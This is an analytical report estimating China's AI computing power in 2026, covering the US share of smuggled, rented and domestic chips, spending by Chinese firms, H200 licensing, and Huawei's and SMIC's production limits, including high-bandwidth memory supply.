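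Nanos and colleagues' figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts suggests a larger stock. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres, it could power about 1.1 million H100s, or enough B200s to match the computing power of 1.7 million H100s. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December 2026, so their figure may include almost a year of smuggling that the other two estimates leave out.

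The estimates for rented chips are much further apart. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of 9 million. For the upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left 16 million. Subtracting the capacity that American AI developers use left 11 million, and further deductions left 9 million. Chinese companies would reach this bound only if they rented every chip on the rental market.

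The lower bound is based on rentals that journalists and companies have reported. Some deals go unreported, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher, though King thought it was probably close to the lower bound. Even large contracts are small compared with these totals. Tencent's $1.2 billion agreement with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 gave it access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 35,000 H100e, or 3% of ChinaTalk's central estimate for rented chips.

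The distance to these data centres seems unlikely to prevent Chinese companies from using them for large training runs, though Zakaria thought it probably would. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so a slow connection to China matters little. The Carnegie Endowment also reported that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

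### Working out the US share

By ChinaTalk's central estimates, US chips inside China total 460,000 + 452,000 = 912,000 H100e. Chinese-made chips add 904,000, so US chips provide 912,000 ÷ 1,816,000, or 50%, of the computing power in China. Including the rented chips, the US total is 1,938,000 out of 2,842,000, or 68%.

China's computing power is split roughly evenly among rented US chips (36%), US chips inside China (32%) and Chinese-made chips (32%). A US cut-off could take away the rented chips, but not the US chips already inside China.

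Only 460,000 of the 1,938,000 US H100e, or 24%, came from sales the US government allowed. Chinese companies smuggled or rented the rest. So the high US share is evidence that Chinese companies want and use American chips, but it is weak evidence of whether permitted sales made them dependent.

The next table changes one estimate at a time and leaves the others at ChinaTalk's central values.

| Estimate changed | US share of chips in China | US share including rented chips |
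| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 68% |
| Smuggled chips: 290,000 (Epoch AI, low end) | 45% | 66% |
| Smuggled chips: 660,000 (Epoch AI, central) | 55% | 70% |
| Smuggled chips: 1.6 million (Epoch AI, high end) | 70% | 77% |
| Chinese-made chips: 560,000 (ChinaTalk, low end) | 62% | 78% |
| Chinese-made chips: 1.1 million (ChinaTalk, high end) | 45% | 64% |
| Rented chips: 670,000 (King, lower bound) | 50% | 64% |
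| Rented chips: 9 million (King, upper bound) | 50% | 92% |

If all of ChinaTalk's ranges are set to favour Chinese chips, the US share of chips in China is 35%, and if they are all set to favour American chips, it is 77%. It is therefore uncertain which country's chips are in the majority there. Including rented chips raises the range to between 52% and 87%, so American chips provide most of the computing power available to Chinese companies even at the low end.

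All of these shares probably understate the American contribution, because H100e measures only the speed of 8-bit arithmetic. The 1.5 million H20s amount to less than half as many H100e as Huawei's 910Cs, but their combined memory bandwidth is almost three times as high. Blackwell chips can also do 4-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 8-bit.

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries, each with 2 million H100e of computing power. One has about 1.5 million chips, including 300,000 of the best in a few tightly connected data centres. The other has about 7 million, nearly all weak. Only the first can train the next generation of leading models, because the second loses too much time moving data between its chips. China's strongest chips are mostly American, so the US share of the computing power suited to the largest training runs is probably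 above 68%.

### An estimate from demand

A day after Zakaria's count appeared, his colleague Nick Corvino published a second estimate, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Corvino started from the work the chips do and reached the same figure, 2.8 million H100e. The two worked separately and compared results only at the end.

Corvino estimated that running AI models for all purposes in China, from chatbots to surveillance, takes 237,000 H100e working around the clock. Businesses that build AI into their own software were the largest item, at about 50,000 H100e. He set that figure at 40% of the American level because Chinese companies use AI less deeply. About 300 million casual users need only 1,000 H100e. Corvino assumed that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, so the work requires 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000 H100e.

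For training, he started with DeepSeek's statement that its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. He raised this by half because he assumed Chinese developers understate their use, then extended it to other developers and kinds of model, for a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. A chip that trains models for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours, so training requires about 128,000 H100e.

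Together these come to about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumed that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, with the rest in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.20 gives the final estimate of 2.8 million H100e.

The 20% came from conversations and from what other analysts commonly assume. At 10% the answer would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million, so this method could have matched almost any plausible count. The method also appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle for part of the day or year. On average, about 237,000 H100e are running for users and 34,000 for training, and dividing that total by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

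ChinaTalk acknowledged that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out. Demand for computing power also doesn't show who made the chips, so even if the total of 2.8 million were exactly right, it would not confirm that 68% of it is American.

### Figures that are easy to misread

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they measure different things. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes rented chips. It also excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its ownership data on 30 April, after publishing the figure, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the group's October estimate that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China,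 including Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100 equivalents includes rented chips, which is why it comes to 14% of a world total of about 20 million.

Mixing owned and rented chips can also lead to double counting. When ByteDance rents chips from Oracle, ownership tables list them as Oracle's, so anyone who adds them to China's total should subtract them from America's.

A reader of ChinaTalk's count pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, but the quoted figure came without any indication of whether those operations use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The total equals about 1.6 million H100e at 16 bits but only 0.8 million at 8 bits, because an H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations a second. It is also unclear whether the officials counted smuggled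 chips.

Adding up central estimates gives a total that looks more exact than it is and can be too low. The ranges for smuggled and rented chips stretch much further upwards than downwards, so a few very high possibilities raise the middle of a combined estimate. For example, Epoch AI combined smuggling estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 and gave more weight to the lower one, yet the result was 660,000, well above the halfway point of 615,000. The evidence doesn't support a more precise figure for the US share than "about two-thirds".

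### Counts from late 2026

The April count is already out of date. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that China had access to 4.6 million H100e and would have 8.8 million in 2027.

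IFP attributed about 24% of China's 2026 computing power to renting and 22% to smuggling, according to a Korean news report, 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. The headline's figure of 46% dependence on Nvidia chips is the sum of these two shares, so it omits the chips that Chinese companies bought legally. If those come to about 500,000 H100e, the US share is roughly 57%. This is lower than ChinaTalk's 68%, but the two groups used different methods, so the difference is weak evidence of a decline.

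Sales of the H200 have barely affected these shares. Grunewald estimated on 11 November that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China since Washington allowed the sales. That estimate may be too low. Six days later, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales for a single quarter, which would be 80,000 H200s at an illustrative price of $30,000 each. Even that many, equivalent to 80,000 H100e, would be less than 2% of IFP's total.

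IFP expected US-designed chips to provide about 65% of the 8.8 million H100e in 2027. If their share in 2026 was 57%, they would provide nearly three-quarters of the capacity added in 2027. More than half of that added US-designed capacity would be rented, since IFP expected rented capacity to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e. But IFP based its forecast on the trend from before the new rule on remote access. If rented capacity stayed at 1 million H100e and nothing else changed, the US share in 2027 would be 56%. If Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity, the share would be 49%.

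Sales inside China are moving away from Nvidia. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), citing the market researcher IDC, reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose to 572,000. Nvidia had 34% of the market by number of chips, but its share of computing power could be quite different. If all its chips were as slow as the H20, they would add about 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), compared with 190,000 to 440,000 for Huawei's, depending on the mix of 910Bs and 910Cs.

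The US share of new sales fell, as expected under the first test if Chinese companies were bridging. But Washington and Beijing both restricted Nvidia's sales during this period, so the fall may reflect what companies could buy more than what they preferred.

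## How computing power is divided between China's largest technology firms and everyone else

Access to computing power varies widely among Chinese companies, which the national totals don't show. ByteDance can afford to fill a rented data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips, while a start-up such as Moonshot may have to rent computing power from a Chinese competitor. Losing US supply would affect companies differently, and some could switch to Chinese chips far more easily than others. Nobody publishes a reliable count of the AI chips each Chinese company owns, so the evidence comes mostly from spending, licences, rental contracts and job advertisements.

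### Chinese companies in the world market

Chinese companies owned about 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e out of roughly 20 million. By Epoch AI's count, that is less than any of the top US cloud companies owned. Google had about 5 million. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the Chinese share has been falling.

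Epoch AI infers who owns the chips by estimating how many each designer sold, mostly from reported revenue, and dividing them among the buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one buys. Epoch AI checks those estimates against the customers' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's estimated share of Nvidia's data-centre sales from 11% to about 13% for 2025 because Meta's spending had grown quickly.

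Epoch AI uses a simpler method for China. It assigns every A800, H800, H20 and Huawei Ascend to China, along with 10% to 20% of the A100s sold before the first controls. But it puts all Chinese buyers in one category, so its data can't show whether Alibaba owns more chips than ByteDance.

The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips, and Epoch AI doesn't know how much the smugglers' customers overlap with Nvidia's official customers. The ownership data also cover only five chip designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one. They leave out chips designed by Alibaba and smaller companies, which total about 200,000 H100e by ChinaTalk's count. Adding these chips and Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling raises Chinese ownership to about 1.9 million H100e, or 9% of the total. The five American companies would still own more than seven times as much.

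Companies also use chips they don't own. OpenAI owns almost none of the chips it runs on, and Epoch AI counts them as belonging to cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separately estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI started from OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity and worked out how many chips of each type that much power could run. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's $16.3 billion bill for cloud computing, gave 1.64 million.

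So one American developer was using about 60% as much computing power as ChinaTalk attributes to all Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Epoch AI's user data cover five American developers and no Chinese ones. Estimating ByteDance's or DeepSeek's computing power by the same method would require a figure for the company's electrical capacity or cloud bill.

### Capital spending

American companies are spending about six times as much as Chinese ones in 2026. The credit-rating agency Moody's expected China's leading technology companies to spend about $140 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. The investment firm Capital Group put the figure at $118 billion, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一*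 (2026) reports that the research firm Rhodium Group counted 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) of investment in AI infrastructure by Chinese companies generally.

| Estimate ($ billion) | China, 2025 | China, 2026 | US, 2026 | US divided by China, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moody's | 65 | 140 | More than 785 | 5.6 |
| Capital Group | 57 | 118 | 791 | 6.7 |
| Rhodium Group | Less than 70 | 139 | About 800 | 5.8 |

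The gap was wider in 2025. Capital Group's figures give a ratio of 7.5 for that year, and Rhodium thought American companies had invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power because a Chinese company may not be able to buy the chips it has budgeted for, and weaker chips give it less computing power for the same money.

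Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in the year to March 2026. By comparison, Epoch AI puts capital spending in 2025 at about $110 billion for Microsoft, $90 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta. Alibaba and Tencent then increased their spending. Caixin Global (2026) reported that in the June quarter of 2026 Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan ($10 billion) and Tencent spent 52.8 billion yuan, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's spending fell to 50.5 billion yuan in the next quarter, still 60% more than a year before.

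ByteDance is private and doesn't publish its capital spending. Crowdfund Insider reported that it planned to spend up to $70 billion. If that figure covers a single year, ByteDance would nearly match Meta's 2025 spending and account for half of Moody's Chinese total. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that by May the company had already raised its 2026 budget by at least 25% and was giving a larger share of it to Chinese chips.

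The platform companies may struggle to keep this up. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, but negative 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. ByteDance has more room to spend. It made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

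These comparisons understate how much computing power the platform companies can use. When Tencent rents Nvidia chips in Japan, the capital spending appears in the accounts of whoever bought the chips, not in Tencent's.

### Platform companies and model developers

The smaller developers have much less income to spend on chips. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, by 张, describes a study of six leading Chinese AI companies that Epoch AI published in October 2026. The six companies' AI revenue was running at about $11 billion a year in September, a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $105 billion. Rhodium reached nearly the same total for seven companies.

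The study's revenue figures appear below, beside what is known about each company's computing power. Z.ai (also called Zhipu) makes the GLM models. MiniMax makes language models, as well as video and companion apps.

| Company | AI revenue a year ($ billion) | Source of computing power | Use of Chinese chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | 4.0 | Owns data centres and rents Nvidia chips abroad | Hiring engineers who know Ascend and Cambricon chips |
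| Alibaba | 2.4 | Owns data centres and has used Nvidia chips abroad | Designs its own |
| Z.ai | About 1.8 | No public breakdown | Trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips |
| Moonshot | About 1.0 | Rents from cloud companies and is hiring to build its own data centres | No public figure |
| DeepSeek | About 1.0 | Hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia | Tried to train on Huawei chips in 2025 |
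| MiniMax | About 0.8 | Relies on renting and is hiring to build its own data centres | No public figure |

The revenue figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover sales of access to their models. They leave out what AI adds to advertising and online shopping, so the gap between the platform companies and the start-ups is much larger than the table shows.

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) provides much of the hiring evidence. ByteDance wanted an engineer to use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to speed up its main system for running language models, so it was clearly still using Nvidia chips for inference. Another ByteDance posting favoured applicants who had optimised programs for Huawei's Ascend chips or for those of Cambricon, a Chinese designer. The researchers guessed that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but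 rarely for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a large model. Z.ai's image model is an exception, but it has only 16 billion weights, probably a tenth to a hundredth as many as the company's largest models.

Job advertisements show which skills a company wants but not how many chips it has. Market-wide figures don't show this either. An analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 55% in 2025. There is no public breakdown of that share by type of buyer, so public data can't show, for example, whether Moonshot relies on Nvidia more heavily than Tencent does.

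DeepSeek probably depends more on US chips than its revenue implies. The Epoch AI study estimated that DeepSeek uses over 70% of its computing power for training, and if Wu and colleagues are right about pre-training, this is the kind of work in which Chinese chips have made the least progress.

Other companies do part of the work of running Chinese start-ups' finished models. The start-ups usually publish their models' weights, so any cloud company can download a model and sell access to it. After Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, its share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek models. The start-ups therefore have less money for chips, but they also need fewer, because a popular model may run mostly on chips that its developer neither owns nor rents.

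Investment also links the two groups. Tencent has invested in five leading start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun) and Alibaba in three, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traced their shareholders through company filings. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%, so it has some reason to keep MiniMax supplied with computing power even though the two compete.

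### State operators and smaller clouds

Figures for the rest of the market are much poorer. There is no reliable public count of the AI chips held by the state telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) or the smaller cloud companies, or of how many of those chips are Nvidia's.

State policy suggests that publicly backed data centres are moving towards domestic chips. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that China was preparing a national network of data centres with at least 80% domestic chips, at a cost of 2 trillion yuan over five years. Officials had projected the same investment in January 2025, according to the research firm Trivium China (2026). The total works out at about $60 billion a year, some of which will pay for buildings and power. Even so, the network would give Chinese chipmakers a large group of customers who could not buy most of their chips from Nvidia.

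Rhodium estimated that state-backed investors provided 47% of the investment in Chinese chips and servers in 2026, compared with about 25% for the AI industry as a whole. Banks, most of them state-owned, provided another 14%.

Some of the publicly funded capacity has been little use to developers. Asia Financial cited a state-linked report that only about 30% of China's AI computing capacity was in use. It also said local subsidies for one project might cover up to 30% of the cost of its chips. Some contractors apparently entered the business just to collect subsidies. A start-up that needs thousands of well-connected chips for a training run can't use idle ones scattered across small sites, so developers can be short of computing power even when many chips are unused.

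Huawei is a cloud operator as well as a chipmaker, and its data centres are an example of computing power from an all-Chinese supply. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Who received H200 licences

The US licences went first to the companies that already had the most computing power. By 14 May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. They were Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, the online retailer JD.com and a handful of distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, but no chips had arrived. The companies named included no independent model developers or telecom operators. Li reported that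 the list had grown by July.

Quartz (2026) reported that customers could buy through the distributors instead of directly from Nvidia. Some chips might have reached smaller companies that way, but there is no public record of the distributors' H200 customers. Of WireScreen's five start-ups, Z.ai would have had particular difficulty getting chips, because it alone was already on a US government restriction list in early 2025.

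Beijing favoured the same companies in its first approvals, which let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s in total while other firms joined a queue, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent*. The US cap would have allowed those three a total of only 225,000. One source said the Chinese conditions were so restrictive that the companies weren't turning their approvals into orders.

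A full American allocation of 75,000 H200s would equal about 4% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but it would be a large amount for a Chinese start-up. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the chips would cost $2.25 billion, which is more than two years of Moonshot's revenue but less than a third of what Alibaba invested in the September quarter of 2026.

Money became less of an obstacle for the start-ups in 2026. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of the year, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. They could probably have paid for many H200s if the US and Chinese governments had let them buy the chips.

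### Whether permitted sales widen the gap

If the licensed chips had arrived in full, they would probably have widened the gap between the platform companies and the start-ups. Alibaba and ByteDance rent out computing power, so other companies would have shared some of the benefit. But when chips are scarce, the owners decide whether their own models or a competitor's get them first.

H200 deliveries have had only a small effect. Even if platform companies received every H200 delivered, about 80,000 by the higher estimate, the chips would add only about 4% to the computing power that ChinaTalk counted inside China. The 1.5 million H20s that China bought earlier would matter more, but no public breakdown shows who has them.

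Renting computing power abroad has probably widened the gap in computing power between China's largest technology firms and other Chinese companies more than permitted chip purchases have, because rented capacity is much larger and the big contracts that journalists have found belong to companies such as ByteDance and Tencent. Wu and colleagues looked for signs of foreign renting in the job advertisements and found none, but this is weak evidence that start-ups don't rent abroad.

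The November 2026 rule on remote access may therefore hurt smaller firms more than the platform companies, even though the platform companies have the most rented capacity to lose. Kok and colleagues reported that bankers had already paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. A platform company that loses capacity in Malaysia will want more of its own chips back for its work in China. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the bank Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba were best placed to compete for domestic capacity because they had invested early in data centres. He thought Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable because they would have to rent from their rivals.

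### Which companies could leave Nvidia

Alibaba is the clearest case of a company with both good access to Nvidia chips and an alternative to them. It received a licence for Nvidia's H200, and in September 2026 its chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the "most powerful" AI chip in China. Baidu also designs its own chips. ByteDance can hire engineers to adapt its programs to run on several brands of chip at once, and spread the cost of that work over an enormous amount of computing.

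Alibaba can design its own chips, but by ChinaTalk's count, all the chips its chip unit had sold provide slightly less computing power than the 75,000 H200s Alibaba could have bought under a single US licence. The count predates the V900, so Alibaba's position may have improved since.

Google's experience suggests that a company with its own chips may still buy Nvidia's. Google's own processors provided almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100 equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that it bought about 9% of Nvidia's data-centre output that year. One reason is that Google rents out computing power, and many cloud customers want Nvidia chips. Alibaba also has a large cloud business, so even if it moved its Qwen models to its own chips, it could still need Nvidia's for customers who are locked in because their programs use CUDA.

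The start-ups have less choice. Those that rent computing power use whatever chips their cloud provider has. DeepSeek has the engineers to try Chinese chips, but according to Ho, it faces a wait of more than a year for the latest ones. That supply problem would keep DeepSeek on Nvidia chips even if its software ran well on Huawei's.

The licences therefore went mainly to the largest buyers, which are the hardest to lock in. One of them, Alibaba, already has its own chip. By early December 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

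## Whether Chinese chips can replace US chips, and when

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance can move their budgets from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers in weeks, but the suppliers need years to expand. AsiaOne reported that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. AsiaOne's sources said that Chinese production could not keep up with demand.

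China could stop importing US AI chips even if its own chipmakers don't match Nvidia. They only have to supply China, rather than the whole world as Nvidia does, and their chips only have to be good enough for the work. Most published comparisons measure Huawei against Nvidia, which is a much harder standard to meet.

### What Huawei can make in 2026

The most detailed estimate comes from a September 2026 study by Epoch AI, which multiplied the number of chips Huawei and Nvidia make by the average computing power of each company's chips. Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. The average Huawei chip has about 0.59 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9 times. Huawei's total output would therefore equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even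 at the ends of the study's ranges most favorable to Huawei, the share would be only 6%.

Some earlier forecasts of Chinese output were far too low. According to McGuire, the US Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now puts Huawei's output alone at four times that number. But Huawei used many foreign parts to make that many chips, and it still needs them. The table divides Huawei's 2026 output by type of memory.

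| Chip | Units | Memory | Computing power (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The unit counts are Epoch AI's central estimates. In the last column, each 950 is equivalent to half an H100, and the 910C makes up the rest of the 880,000 H100e, at about 0.79 H100e per chip. By these estimates, chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 14% of Huawei's computing power for the year, and chips with foreign HBM provide 43%.

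### The two versions of the Ascend 950

Huawei pairs the same processor with two kinds of memory because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. Processing a prompt (prefill) depends mostly on arithmetic speed, while generating the answer (decode) depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

The 950PR is for prefill. It has 128 gigabytes of memory but reads 1.6 terabytes a second, half as fast as the 910C. In a picture said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the processor to be HBM, so Epoch AI thinks it is similar to LPDDR, a cheaper type used in phones and laptops. The 950DT, due at the end of 2026, is for decode and reads 4 terabytes a second.

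For a single user of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the 950PR would need about 44 milliseconds to generate each token and the 950DT about 17.5, compared with 14.6 for Nvidia's H200. The 950DT is therefore a fairly close substitute for the H200 when serving a few users at a time, but a poor one for training or heavy loads, because it does only half as much arithmetic per second.

Price may help the 950DT. No reliable price is available, but at the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes, it would provide as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip, at $40,000. The B300 would still do 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

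### Manufacturing and yield

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Huawei's new processors with a process in the 5 to 7 nanometre class. (These labels now mostly name generations of manufacturing, not physical measurements.) SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

The difference comes largely from the machines that print the circuits. Export controls keep the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which is slower and leaves more room for error. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030. SMIC and TSMC will both improve their processes before then, so TSMC should keep its twofold lead in density.

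SMIC also has trouble making large dies, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with an average density D, the share of dies of area A that have none is e^(−D × A). Epoch AI illustrated this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%, meaning that 70% of the dies work. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same density gives much lower yields for AI chips:

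| Die | Area (square millimetres) | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone chip | 137 | 70% |
| One of the Ascend 950's two dies | About 400 | 35% |
| One of the Ascend 910C's two dies | About 665 | 18% |
| Close to the largest die a foundry can print | 800 | 12% |

Actual yields could be higher, since designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. But the calculation helps explain why Huawei followed the 910C with a weaker chip. At these yields, a wafer provides enough good dies for about 3.3 times as many 950s as 910Cs. Each 950 has roughly two-thirds of the 910C's computing power, so a wafer of 950s provides about twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

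McGuire suggested that the weaker design might mean SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in quantity, and that TSMC had made most or all of the earlier ones. That fits the yield explanation, since Huawei could use large dies while TSMC was making them.

SMIC can probably still make more dies than Huawei has memory for. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, expected SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for the available dies. That would be about 4 million H100e, or four and a half times what Epoch AI expects.

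### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is hard to make because a manufacturer must get three things right, which ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* lists as the memory dies, the base die that routes signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that joins the dies. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is good at ordinary memory but has only begun to make HBM.

Epoch AI assumed that CXMT's HBM capacity would rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so an Ascend completed in December 2026 contains memory that CXMT began making in July, well before its capacity reached 30,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI also assumed that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, plus all the HBM from XMC, a much smaller maker.

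Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) gives a higher estimate, reporting in May that CXMT was moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, the generation used in the H100. But CXMT can't sell those wafers as HBM until it can stack them reliably. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that CXMT had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but ran into production problems and had not placed orders for mass production. CXMT also gives up revenue from ordinary memory with each wafer it converts, and Borecraft reported that contract prices for that memory were rising by about 60% in a quarter.

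No Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of 25 November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Yet Huawei was shipping chips with what it called its own HBM, without naming the manufacturer. The 240,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would need nearly a million stacks of Chinese HBM. So a Chinese factory may be making more HBM than outsiders know, or Huawei may be using foreign memory or have made fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI expected. If Huawei had no Chinese HBM, its 2026 output would fall to about 760,000 H100e.

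Huawei will present its own HBM design at a chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). Having a design is still some way from being able to manufacture it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* expected volume production of Chinese HBM3 in 2026 or 2027, but said that stacking and packaging could limit supply even if the memory dies were good.

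Beijing seems to agree that memory is the main problem. According to Patel and colleagues, when Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its export controls in 2025, they asked about high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not about TSMC or lithography machines.

### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

People who took apart a 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Epoch AI, Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo, despite the US controls.

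TSMC made 2.9 million dies for Huawei, more than enough for every Ascend in ChinaTalk's count of China's computing power. The 600,000 910Bs in the count have one die each and the 650,000 910Cs have two, for a total of 1.9 million. SMIC made some of those 1.9 million, so Huawei must have lost or kept some of TSMC's dies. Still, much of the 904,000 H100e in the count is better described as "Chinese-designed" than "Chinese-made".

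Chinese companies rushed to buy the HBM before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues found that they obtained 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, which delivered 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement.

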